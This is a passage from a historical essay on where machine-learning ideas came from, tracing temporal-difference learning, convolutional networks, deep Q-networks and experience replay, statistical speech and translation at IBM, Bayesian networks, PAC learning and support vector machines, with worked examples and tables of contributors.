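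Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ positions. Barto calculated that conventional dynamic programming would have needed more than 1,000 years to go through them once on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon learned from more than a million games. The games covered only a tiny fraction of the positions, but these were the ones that tend to come up in play, and the network could generalise from them to similar ones. Samuel's checkers program never reached expert level. Barto puts TD-Gammon near the level of the strongest grandmasters, while he and Sutton write in their textbook that it eventually became better than the best human players.

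### Who did the joining?

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman | Mathematics | RAND | A few years | Book and mathematics journal | Nineteenth-century mechanics |
| Samuel | Electrical engineering | IBM | About ten years | IBM's research journal | Shannon's proposal for chess |
| Rescorla and Wagner | Psychology | Psychology, Yale | A few years | Psychology book | Animal experiments |
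| Klopf | Unclear (a physiologist, according to Barto) | US Air Force | Unclear | Air Force report | Law of effect |
| Barto | Computer and communication sciences | University of Massachusetts | About six years, to 1983 | Engineering journal | Animal learning and Klopf |
| Sutton | Computer science (first degree in psychology) | GTE Laboratories | Ten years, to 1988 | Machine learning journal | Animal learning and Klopf |
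| Watkins | Cambridge doctorate, field unclear | Doctoral student | Unclear | Thesis | Dynamic programming |
| Tesauro | Physics | IBM | About five years on backgammon | Machine learning journal | Temporal differences and backpropagation |

In March 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery gave Barto and Sutton the 2024 Turing Award. ACM (2025) said that observations from psychology had motivated them. Barto had a doctorate in computer science, as did Sutton by 1988, so the simplest reading of the table is that insiders assembled ideas that outsiders supplied. But Sutton was already describing rules based on successive predictions in 1978, when his only degree was in psychology. For the step that mattered most, he was much closer to a convert than his doctorate suggests. Tesauro was clearly a convert.

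It is less clear that the discovery of temporal-difference learning required psychology. Samuel reached a form of the method from chess. Ian Witten, whose work grew out of earlier trial-and-error machines, published the basic rule in 1977 as part of a controller for the kind of decision problem Bellman had defined. Sutton and Barto did not come across his paper until 1981. John Holland, who worked on adaptive systems at Michigan, developed something similar for his own learning programs. Since several people trying to build machines arrived at the rule or something close to it, it probably would have become known without Pavlov's research.

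Psychology's contribution was probably to show that prediction is a problem of its own. A checkers program or a controller has to both predict and act, which makes its prediction rule easy to overlook. Pavlov's dog can't influence whether food arrives, so models of the dog deal only with prediction. Sutton had been working on such models for ten years when he isolated the prediction rule and proved that it worked in important special cases.

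Sutton and Barto say that animal learning and Klopf shaped their early work and that they recognised the connection to Samuel only afterwards. Barto calls the link to dynamic programming the most surprising of all. This is their own recollection, but Sutton's papers from 1978 on do concern animals. Control theory contributed differently, through Bellman's equation, which gave them a theory of why their method worked and gave Watkins a better method. In *Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1990) connected the model of conditioning to engineers' problems.

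Reinforcement learning did not change what most machine learning researchers worked on in the 1980s. Barto describes it as marginal to AI until recently and recalls that it always had sceptics. Although it had a theory and a striking success by 1992, it reached most of the field only after researchers combined it with large neural networks, first in programs that played video games and later in language models. By then, neuroscientists had found that the activity of dopamine cells in the brain is much like temporal-difference errors.

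## How much did neuroscience contribute to convolutional networks and deep reinforcement learning?

In 2013 the London company DeepMind presented a program that learned to play Atari video games from rewards. It processed the screen with a convolutional network, a kind of neural network that people usually trace to experiments on cats. It also learned from a store of past experience, which DeepMind later compared to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories. People who think neuroscience drives progress in AI often cite these two examples.

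### Simple and complex cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who had both trained as doctors, began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats in 1958. Each cell responded to light in only one region of the retina, its receptive field. In what they called simple cells, light in one part of the field excited the cell and light in the part alongside inhibited it, so the cell responded best to a bar or an edge at one angle in one exact place. In 1962 they described complex cells, which also prefer one angle but respond wherever the bar falls within a larger field. They suggested that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that prefer the same angle in slightly different places, and fires if any of them does.

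Kunihiko Fukushima, an electrical engineer at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, turned this proposal into a network for recognising patterns. His neocognitron (1980) alternates two kinds of layer. S-cells detect features, as simple cells do, and each C-cell responds if any of several neighbouring S-cells has detected its feature. Later layers repeat the arrangement over larger areas, until a cell at the top responds to a whole digit even if it is shifted or distorted. The network learned from unlabelled examples by strengthening the connections of whichever S-cell responded most to a pattern and copying the new strengths to all the S-cells that detected the same feature elsewhere.

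Convolutional networks copy the same feature detectors across the whole image, but this idea did not come from Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, points out that their 1959 paper already contradicted it, because simple cells had fields of different shapes, ranging from 4 to 10 degrees across. The pair later found that, in monkeys, fields grow larger away from the centre of vision. Any model simplifies, so Fukushima could still owe Hubel and Wiesel a debt, and Gershman accepts that he did. But using identical detectors everywhere turned out to be one of the most useful parts of the design.

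### One detector at every position

Using the same weights at every position is called weight sharing, and the calculation it produces is a convolution. For a single row of pixels $x$, the unit at position $i$ computes

$$h_i = f\Big(b_i + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} w_k\, x_{i+k}\Big)$$

where $w_0$ to $w_{K-1}$ are the shared weights, $b_i$ is the unit's own threshold and $f$ is a smooth function like the $\sigma$ of backpropagation. Leaving out $b_i$ and $f$, a detector with the two weights $(-1, +1)$ finds places where dark changes to light. On the row 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 it gives 1, 0, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and the output becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the response moves with the edge. A further layer, which plays the part of the complex cells, might average each neighbouring pair of outputs. It gives 0.5, 0 in both cases, so a small shift has made no difference.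 (Another shift of one pixel would change it, because the edge would cross from one pair to the next.)

Yann LeCun, one of the independent inventors of backpropagation, had moved to AT&T Bell Laboratories by the time he applied it to a convolutional network. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained the network on 7,291 digits and tested it on another 2,007, all from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. Each digit was a 16-by-16-pixel image. The first hidden layer had 12 detectors, each of which applied the same 25 weights at 64 positions. The layer therefore had 19,968 connections but only 1,068 adjustable numbers (300 shared weights and 768 thresholds). The whole network had 64,660 connections and 9,760 adjustable numbers.

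After 23 passes through the training digits, which took three days on a Sun workstation, the convolutional network got 10 of them wrong. It got 102 test digits wrong, an error rate of 5.0%. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of 40 units, each connected to every pixel, got 8.1% wrong. Because that network had 10,690 weights, slightly more than the convolutional one, the improvement can't have come just from having fewer weights. Sharing weights gave the convolutional network six times as many connections with about the same number of weights, and those connections suited the problem.

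LeCun's stated reasons for the design were mostly about engineering. He argued that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in the others, and that a network with fewer adjustable numbers should generalise better from the same amount of data. He credited weight sharing to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, who had used it to teach a network to tell a T from a C wherever the letter appeared. He justified the use of local features by citing earlier work on pattern recognition. A companion paper, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989), called its network's alternating layers "reminiscent of the Neocognitron", with the notable difference that the network used backpropagation. It cited Fukushima but not Hubel and Wiesel. LeCun has since traced the idea to their 1962 paper, which is consistent with these citations because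 the idea reached him at least partly through Fukushima.

Speech researchers also used weight sharing, for a reason unrelated to vision. Alex Waibel, working in Japan with Hinton and others, built a network to recognise the sounds "b", "d" and "g". A sound may come slightly earlier or later in a recording, so the network used the same weights at every moment. It recognised 98.5% of the sounds correctly, against 93.7% for the standard statistical method. LeCun and colleagues mentioned a version of this network with about 18,000 connections and 1,800 adjustable parameters, which had taken 18 days to train on a small supercomputer.

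Convolutional networks took the alternation of detecting and pooling, and the idea of repeating it in a hierarchy, from research on the cat's visual cortex. Engineers contributed gradient training and the argument for sharing weights. Local features have a mixed origin, since in the 1960s Minsky and Papert were analysing perceptrons whose units each covered a small area, for mathematical reasons.

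### Atari and the replay memory

The Atari program combined a convolutional network with Watkins's Q-learning. Few researchers expected the combination to work. TD-Gammon's approach had been less successful in chess, Go and checkers, and theorists had shown that when a neural network estimates the values in Q-learning, the estimates can diverge, getting worse instead of settling. Most reinforcement learning researchers had therefore kept to linear formulas.

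Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, called their program a deep Q-network. Its input was the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and it had one output for each action the player could take. Training lowered the loss

$$L(\theta) = \Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^2$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $\theta^-$ for an earlier copy of them. The bracket is the error in Q-learning's update. In the version of 2015, the program refreshed the copy only at intervals, so that the target did not move every time the weights did.

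The program stored each state, action, reward and next state in a memory of the latest million frames, and after each action it trained on 32 of these records chosen at random. Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for this method, called experience replay. First, the program can use each experience many times. Second, consecutive frames are nearly identical, so learning from them in order is inefficient, and a random selection varies more. Third, the network's current choices determine its new experience. For example, if it currently rates moving left highest, nearly all its new experience comes from the left of the screen, and its weights may end up in a bad state. Old records from other parts of the game prevent this.

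The 2013 program used the same design and settings for all seven games it played. It beat a human expert at Breakout (168 points against 31), Enduro and Pong, but scored 1,705 at Seaquest, where the human scored 28,010. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2015) extended the test to 49 games. The 2015 program reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them, but still failed at games that need long plans, such as Montezuma's Revenge.

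The *Nature* paper also reported results from shorter training runs on five games, in which the team removed replay, the separate copy of the weights, or both.

| Game | Full program | No separate copy | No replay | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 316.8 | 240.7 | 10.2 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 1,006.3 | 831.4 | 141.9 | 29.1 |
| River Raid | 7,446.6 | 4,102.8 | 2,867.7 | 1,453.0 |
| Seaquest | 2,894.4 | 822.6 | 1,003.0 | 275.8 |
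| Space Invaders | 1,088.9 | 826.3 | 373.2 | 302.0 |

Without replay, the program lost 97% of its score at Breakout and more than 60% at each of the other games. Removing the separate copy did less damage, except at Seaquest, where it did more damage than removing replay. Nobody has offered a biological explanation for the separate copy. The convolutional network also mattered, since the program scored only 3.0 at Breakout when a linear formula replaced it.

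### The hippocampal story

In 2013 Mnih and colleagues credited experience replay to a technical report on robots by Long-Ji Lin. Lin published the method in 1992 as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, combining it with Q-learning and a small neural network. He thought it wasteful for a robot to use an experience only once when trial and error is slow and expensive. The 2013 paper did not mention neuroscience.

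By 2015 Mnih and colleagues were describing replay as "biologically inspired". They still cited Lin, but they also cited a 1995 theory of memory and a review of how the hippocampus reactivates recent experience during rest. The theory, by Rumelhart's collaborator James McClelland with Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly, holds that the hippocampus stores an event after one exposure and then replays it, mixed with others, so that the cortex can learn from it slowly. Two of the authors added since 2013, Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, were neuroscientists who had studied the hippocampus. Hassabis had also co-founded DeepMind. The paper's list of contributions credits Hassabis with helping to conceive the work, but Kumaran only with helping to write the paper.

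In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) went further, writing that memory theories had "directly inspired" experience replay. They compared the program's memory to "a very primitive hippocampus". The method itself can't easily have come from those theories, because Lin published it three years before the 1995 theory. But the theories may have led DeepMind to choose it. Hassabis ran the company in 2013, although he didn't co-write that year's paper, and a short paper for machine learning researchers might leave out such a motive. The method could also have reached the team through engineering, since Martin Riedmiller, who co-wrote both papers, had published a form of Q-learning in 2005 that kept its experience and retrained a network on all of it.

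Hassabis and colleagues also mention that McClelland's theory was a response to a fault in artificial networks, which tend to lose the ability to do an old task as they learn a new one. So part of what DeepMind borrowed from neuroscience originally came from neural network research.

Accounts of later improvements also mention the hippocampus. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) describes a program that replays the most informative records more often and beat the original on 41 of 49 games. Hassabis and colleagues noted that the hippocampus also seems to favour rewarding events. Mnih and colleagues had already suggested the change in 2013, by analogy with prioritized sweeping, a 1993 planning method that updates the most important states first.

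### Dopamine

The clearest influence ran from machine learning to neuroscience. Wolfram Schultz, a neurophysiologist, recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys that received drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once a light or sound reliably came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If the signal came but the juice did not, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

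Peter Dayan and Read Montague, who had both worked with Sejnowski, recognised temporal-difference errors in these recordings and published the explanation with Wolfram Schultz in *Science* in 1997. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and $\gamma = 1$, so that the error is the reward plus the change in prediction. Before training, nothing predicts the juice, so the error when it arrives is $1 + 0 - 0 = 1$. After training, the signal raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error is $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$ when the signal appears and $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$ when the juice arrives. If the juice doesn't come, the error is $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$. Dayan knew the theory well, having proved with Watkins in 1992 that Q-learning converges.

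Something similar happened with distributional reinforcement learning, which Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos at DeepMind proposed in 2017. It learns the whole range of rewards that might follow, instead of their average. One way is to keep many predictors that learn at different rates from rewards above and below their predictions. If a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10, an ordinary predictor settles at 5. A predictor that learns three times as fast from rewards above its prediction settles where $3(10 - V) = V$, at 7.5, and one with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together, their predictions show how widely the rewards vary.

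In 2020 Dabney and colleagues, with Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, looked for such predictors in the brain by reanalyzing recordings of dopamine cells in mice given unpredictable amounts of juice. The cells switched from a dip in firing to a burst at different amounts of juice, in a pattern that matched optimistic and pessimistic predictors. If every cell had reported the same error, they would all have switched at the same amount. In 2025 Adam Lowet, Uchida and colleagues reported that cells in the striatum, which receives dopamine signals, also represent the spread of possible rewards.

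Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues disputed this interpretation in 2022, arguing that dopamine release in mice better fits a kind of learning in which the animal looks back from a reward to find its cause. Even if they are right, neuroscientists spent 25 years designing experiments around an equation from machine learning.

### Inspiration or hindsight?

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
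|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubel and Wiesel | Medicine | Johns Hopkins, then Harvard | About four years, to 1962 | Physiology journal | Experiments on cats |
| Fukushima | Electrical engineering | NHK laboratories | About ten years on models of vision | *Biological Cybernetics* | Hubel and Wiesel |
| LeCun | Computer science | AT&T Bell Laboratories | About two years on this design | *Neural Computation* | Fukushima, weight sharing and backpropagation |
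| Lin | Computer science | Doctoral student, Carnegie Mellon | A few years | Machine learning journal and thesis | Reuse of costly data |
| Mnih | Computer science | DeepMind | Probably about a year | Workshop paper, then *Nature* | Q-learning, convolution and replay |
| Hassabis | Cognitive neuroscience | DeepMind | Unclear | *Nature* | The same |

Hassabis and colleagues claimed that neuroscience helps AI by suggesting new algorithms and by confirming existing ones, since an algorithm that the brain also uses is probably worth more effort. Their definition of neuroscience is very wide. It covers psychology and every other field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, so Thorndike's experiments on cats and the work of Rumelhart's group both count. They also wrote that AI researchers often borrow from neuroscience without acknowledgement. That may be true, but it is hard to check,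 because even a paper that never mentions biology would be consistent with it. One of their examples is dropout, a training method that switches off random units, which they trace to the randomness of real neurons. But when Hinton's group published the full account of dropout in 2014, they motivated it with a theory of why sexual reproduction evolved.

Hassabis and his three colleagues all worked at DeepMind, which Gershman says was founded on the principle that building intelligence and understanding the brain are one project. Gershman is a neuroscientist, so he had more to gain from agreeing with them. He argues that nobody can find a principle in recordings of neurons without already having some idea of what computation to look for, and that this idea has usually come from elsewhere, such as information theory or statistical mechanics. The dopamine work supports him, especially the 2020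 study, because the recordings already existed and nobody had looked for that pattern before engineers had a use for it. He thinks the brain is more useful for checking algorithms than for suggesting them. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists then find it in the brain, the algorithm is probably on the right track. Hassabis and colleagues also proposed using the brain as a check, so the two sides disagree mainly about its value as a source of algorithms.

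### Without the biology

Experience replay would almost certainly exist without the neuroscience, since Lin introduced it to avoid wasting experience. Research on the hippocampus may have made DeepMind more willing to rely on it, but the engineering reasons given in the 2013 paper would have been enough.

Neuroscience's contribution to convolutional networks is harder to judge. Rumelhart's group shared weights to recognise letters in 1985, and Waibel's group did so for speech a few years later, so even without neuroscience somebody would probably have applied the method to photographs and handwriting by the early 1990s. It is less certain that they would have added pooling, although image processing offers many reasons to reduce resolution in stages. But Fukushima had developed the whole architecture except gradient training by 1980, by modelling the visual system. The biology probably brought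 the design forward by some years, though that may have made little difference to the field, because most of computer vision ignored convolutional networks until 2012.

The answer changes if the test removes all of neuroscience instead of a single finding. Without McCulloch's interest in nerve cells, or Hebb's and Rosenblatt's in learning, there might have been no neural networks for LeCun to modify. Engineers could have reached trainable layered functions through control theory, but nobody in that field was trying to recognise handwriting. Neuroscience also brought people into machine learning. Hassabis studied the hippocampus before co-founding DeepMind, which hired Mnih, Silver and Riedmiller, and it is hard to say who else would have funded their work on Atari games in 2013.

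The brain's most obvious advantage, its energy efficiency, has had less influence. The brain runs on about as much power as a light bulb. When Harvard set up an institute to study natural and artificial intelligence together, Gershman suggested to its directors that they limit its computers to the same amount of power, but they did not.

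## Did statisticians take over machine learning from outside in the 1990s?

When LeCun's network learned to read zip codes in 1989, most AI researchers still wrote rules by hand. Their main commercial product was the expert system, pioneered by Edward Feigenbaum, a former student of Simon's. It stores a specialist's knowledge as "if-then" rules and chains them to reach conclusions. An expert system could work well on a narrow task, such as deciding which loans a bank customer qualified for. But in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research that draws on 45 interviews, Koch and Peterson (2024) describe a medical system that diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had written a rule connecting those diseases with sex. The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s.

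In the 1990s, methods that estimate probabilities from data replaced hand-written rules in much of AI. Neural networks, which had only recently returned, also lost ground to newer statistical methods by the end of the decade. Most of the people who brought these methods into AI were not statisticians, though the change can look like a takeover from outside because statistics already had its own departments and journals.

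### Speech as a noisy message

Frederick Jelinek wrote his doctoral thesis at MIT on Shannon's information theory and taught the subject at Cornell for ten years. In 1972 he had no plans for the summer, so he asked a friend at IBM for work, and within weeks he was running its new speech recognition group. Jelinek recalls in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (2009) that only four of the group's members knew anything about speech.

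Information theorists study how to recover a message after noise has corrupted it. Jelinek's group treated a speaker's words $W$ as the message and the sound $A$ as its corrupted form. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, then says which words to choose:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

Here $P(A \mid W)$ is the probability that those words would produce that sound, and $P(W)$ is the probability that anyone would say them. Suppose "a bowl of I scream" would produce the sound with probability 0.3 and "a bowl of ice cream" with probability 0.2. If the second phrase is a thousand times more common, it is the better guess, because the product of its two probabilities is much higher.

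The group estimated $P(W)$ by counting how often each word followed the previous two in a large collection of text. Many valid three-word sequences never appear in the collection, and a probability of zero would make them impossible to recognise, so the group mixed in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. Shannon had described this kind of model in 1948. Liberman's obituary *Fred Jelinek* (2010) credits Jelinek with persuading language engineers to return to Shannon's approach.

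Robert Mercer, who had a doctorate in computer science, joined because IBM had cancelled the project he had been hired for. Peter Brown, also a computer scientist, came in the early 1980s. In *Twenty Years of Bitext*, Brown and Mercer (2013) say they started on translation in 1987 or 1988, while Jelinek was on holiday and unable to object, but Jelinek remembered choosing the topic with Mercer on walks after lunch. The researchers reused the formula from speech recognition, treating a French sentence as an English one corrupted by noise, and took their data from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

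The program's data did not show which French word matched which English one. It inferred the matches with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which alternates between guessing the matches and re-estimating the probabilities. Suppose its only data are "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first the algorithm splits the count for each French word equally between the two English words paired with it. "The" receives a total of 1 from "la" and 0.5 each from "maison" and "fleur", so its probability of becoming "maison" is 0.25. The probability that "house" becomes "maison" is 0.5. In the next round the algorithm therefore assigns two-thirds of the count for "maison" to "house", which raises that probability to 0.57, and further rounds push it towards 1.

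In 1988, an anonymous reviewer for the main conference on computational linguistics wrote of a submitted paper that "the crude force of computers is not science". The conference accepted the paper anyway.

### Did Jelinek fire the linguists?

People usually quote Jelinek as saying that every time he fired a linguist, the speech recogniser got better, but the wording is uncertain. According to a page of quotations, *Fred Jelinek*, the textbook authors Daniel Jurafsky and James Martin report his own version as "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up". Jelinek dated the remark to a December 1988 workshop, but the workshop's published report does not include it.

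Jelinek mentions no firings in his memoir. IBM had lent his group three linguists, and they returned to their own department around 1978. One of them, Stan Petrick, had promised to "just make a little grammar" of English and never did. The group switched from artificial sentences to real office correspondence at about the same time, so comparing recognition rates before and after the linguists left would mean little.

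Jelinek was not hostile to linguistics. As a student he sat in on Noam Chomsky's lectures and wanted to switch to linguistics, but his adviser made him finish his doctorate first. He later paid the University of Lancaster to mark up the grammar of a large body of English sentences. Mark Liberman, a linguist, writes in Language Log's *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational Linguistics* (2010) that Jelinek's favourite adjective for his own word-counting models was "moronic", and that he meant it as a challenge to do better.

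Linguists also helped. Fred Damerau, another of the three, found the group its first usable text, a collection of patents on lasers. Brown and Mercer eventually built French verb forms and some simple grammar into their translation system. Brown said that they had nothing against linguistics and "just didn't know any". Statistical methods did beat hand-written grammars, but the quip is poor evidence that linguists made the system worse.

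### DARPA keeps score

Until the 1980s, DARPA, the US defence research agency, had few ways to judge the AI research it paid for. Koch and Peterson quote an official history that describes programme managers watching speakers at meetings for signs of nervousness. Speech research had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline.

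In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager, proposed that research groups should compete on a benchmark of recordings they had not heard before, and that they should have to share their methods. His colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based recogniser from Carnegie Mellon and a statistical one from the company BBN. BBN's system used a hidden Markov model, which treats a word as a sequence of unseen states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities. It won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part.

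This account is based on interviews, and one interviewee, John Makhoul, had helped build the winning system. But other evidence supports it. Ney (2013), who led the statistical team in a German project on spoken translation, reports that judges marked 29% of the statistical system's translations as wrong, compared with 51% to 62% for three rivals. The judges did not know which system had produced each sentence. DARPA's own translation tests in the early 1990s were less one-sided. Judges found the IBM system's English more fluent than that of Systran, an established rule-based program, but less faithful to the French.

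Shared tests settled arguments because the two sides could use them without agreeing about language. Brown recalls meetings in which his group discussed algorithms while others discussed semantics, and neither understood the other. Both could understand a word error rate. It also helped that funding depended on the tests. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, say that no other sort of programme could have got American funding at the time. The abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011) describes the tests as originally a protection against fraud. Other fields copied them, and they are the model for ImageNet, the image contest that later made neural networks famous.

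The drawback was that a useful method could still lose. Researchers who wanted to explain how people understand speech had no score to report.

### Expert systems learn probability

Many expert systems handled uncertainty by attaching a number to each rule to show how strongly it held, but the numbers combined badly. Suppose one rule is that wet grass suggests rain, and another is that a running sprinkler makes the grass wet. Both are sensible, but a program that chains them will treat a running sprinkler as evidence of rain.

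Judea Pearl, an electrical engineer by training who taught computer science at UCLA, solved this in the 1980s with what he called Bayesian networks. Each variable is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and the network specifies only the probabilities of each node's values given its direct causes. If rain and the sprinkler each have a 10% chance, independently, and either one wets the grass, then seeing wet grass raises the probability of rain to 53%. Learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it back to 10%.

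Pearl's exact method for updating the probabilities worked only when no two nodes had more than one path between them. In 1988 the statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter removed that limit by grouping variables into clusters that form a tree. Their example was a chest clinic with eight yes-or-no variables, including smoking, bronchitis and a recent visit to Asia. A full probability table for these variables needs 255 numbers, and their network needs 18. They published in a statistics journal, but the problem came from AI, and their title mentioned expert systems.

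### How many examples are enough?

In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a Harvard computer scientist who studied computational complexity, defined what it means for a machine to learn efficiently. His definition became known as probably approximately correct learning. A method meets it if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it finds a rule whose error is at most $\varepsilon$, and if the examples and computing time it needs grow at most polynomially as the problem gets larger or as $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ get smaller.

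For a finite set of $H$ candidate rules, one of which is right, it is enough to pick any rule that fits $m$ examples, where

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln H + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

If a rule can require, forbid or ignore each of ten yes-or-no features, there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible rules. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 140 examples. A rule that is wrong more than 10% of the time has less than one chance in two million of fitting all 140, so it is unlikely that any such rule among the 59,049 will fit them all. The argument assumes only that the examples come from the same source as the future cases. It gives a worst-case guarantee, the kind that the physicists' average-case calculations often improved on.

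The formula is useless for a perceptron, because a perceptron has infinitely many possible weights. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had dealt with that case in Moscow around 1970, in work that few American computer scientists knew. They replaced the number of rules with the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane this number is three, because any four points have some labelling, such as exclusive-or, that no line can produce. Computer scientists combined the two theories in the late 1980s.

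### The widest gap

Vapnik had a doctorate in statistics but had spent nearly thirty years at an institute of control sciences. In 1990 he moved to Bell Laboratories, where LeCun worked. He published the support vector machine there in 1992 with Bernhard Boser, who had co-written LeCun's zip code paper, and Isabelle Guyon, whose doctorate was on neural networks.

The idea starts from a weakness of the perceptron rule, which stops at the first boundary that separates the training examples. Suppose two examples of one class lie at (0,0) and (−1,0), and two of the other at (2,2) and (4,1). The vertical line $x_1 = 1$ separates them and passes within 1 unit of the nearest points. The diagonal $x_1 + x_2 = 2$ also separates them, and its nearest points are 1.41 away. This distance is the margin, and no other line has a larger one here. In general the method finds the weights $w$ and threshold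 $b$ that

$$\text{minimise } \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i + b) \ge 1 \text{ for every example}$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ according to class. The margin is $1/\|w\|$, so smaller weights mean a wider gap. In the example $w = (0.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. Only (0,0) and (2,2) touch the edge of the gap, and these are the support vectors. If (4,1) moved further away or disappeared, the line would stay where it is.

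Vapnik's guarantee follows from that last fact. Remove one example, train on the others and test on the one removed. If it was not a support vector, the boundary has not moved and the answer is right. Only support vectors can cause mistakes, which leads to the bound that Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gives:

$$\text{expected error} \le \frac{\text{expected number of support vectors}}{N-1}$$

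With 1,000 examples and 30 support vectors on average, the expected error is at most about 3%. The bound applies to the average over possible training sets, so it doesn't limit the error for any particular one, and it assumes that the classes can be separated. For the four points above, the bound is two-thirds, which is too high to be useful.

The number of features does not appear in the bound, which encouraged researchers to add features until a flat boundary could separate the classes. For example, a flat boundary can separate the exclusive-or classes if the inputs are $+1$ and $-1$ and the program also receives their product. A 256-pixel digit has about 186 million products of up to four pixels, but the method never computes them. It needs only the similarity between pairs of examples, and one short calculation of $(1 + x\cdot z)^4$ gives a suitable value. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik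 extended the method to overlapping classes by allowing some examples to fall on the wrong side of the boundary, with a penalty. They called the result "support-vector networks".

On the zip code digits, Breiman reports an error of 4.1% for a support vector machine and 5.1% for a neural network designed for the task. The difference is only about 20 digits out of 2,007, but the support vector machine had no built-in knowledge of images. It also had a single best solution that a standard procedure could find, whereas training a neural network took repeated attempts and a lot of tuning.

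### A statistician's complaint

Leo Breiman began as a probability theorist, resigned his university post, and worked as a consultant for thirteen years before joining Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. One client, the US Environmental Protection Agency, wanted to use a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments, to tell whether it contained chlorine. The standard statistical methods did not suit spectra of varying length. Breiman built a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

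Breiman saw two cultures in data analysis. Data modellers assume a formula for how nature produced the data, estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. Algorithmic modellers treat nature as a black box and judge a method by how well it predicts new cases. He counted 98% of statisticians as data modellers. Algorithmic modelling had grown since the mid-1980s among "young computer scientists, physicists and engineers plus a few aging statisticians", and he thought his fellow statisticians had shut themselves out of some of the most interesting problems of the time.

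His main technical objection was that many different formulas can fit the same data about equally well. A statistician looking for the best five of 30 variables has about 140,000 combinations to choose from, and several may predict almost equally well while pointing to different variables as important. Drawing conclusions from just one of them is therefore risky.

The 98% was a guess, and Breiman was promoting his own algorithm, random forests, which takes a vote among many decision trees, though he reported that it did worse than the neural network on the zip codes. David Cox, an eminent statistician, replied that science usually starts from a question, and that prediction without some understanding of the process is risky when conditions change. That is a good defence of data modelling, but it doesn't contradict Breiman's history. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, also describes computer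 scientists who largely ignored traditional statistics and often succeeded.

### Takeover, merger or borrowing?

| Figure | Highest degree | Post | Time on the problem before the result | Where published | Source of the central idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelinek | Electrical engineering | IBM | About four years, to 1976 | Engineering journals | Information theory |
| Brown and Mercer | Computer science | IBM | About three years on translation | *Computational Linguistics* | Jelinek's speech model |
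| Pearl | Electrical engineering | Computer science, UCLA | About six years, to 1988 | AI conferences and book | Probability theory |
| Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter | Statistics | Aalborg University; Medical Research Council | A few years | Statistics journal | Probability theory |
| Valiant | Computer science | Harvard | Unclear | Computing journal | Complexity theory |
| Vapnik | Statistics | Moscow, then Bell Laboratories | Nearly 30 years | Learning theory workshop | Statistics and geometry |
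| Boser and Guyon | Electrical engineering; physics | Bell Laboratories | Two years at most | The same | The same |
| Cortes | Computer science | Bell Laboratories | A few years | Machine learning journal | The same |
| Breiman | Mathematics | Consultant, then statistics, Berkeley | About ten years, to 1984 | Book on decision trees | Consulting problems |

Language technology comes closest to an outside takeover. Jelinek's group had little training in linguistics, took its model from telecommunications, and displaced people who had worked on language for decades. But the newcomers were engineers and computer scientists, and their idea went back to Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal.

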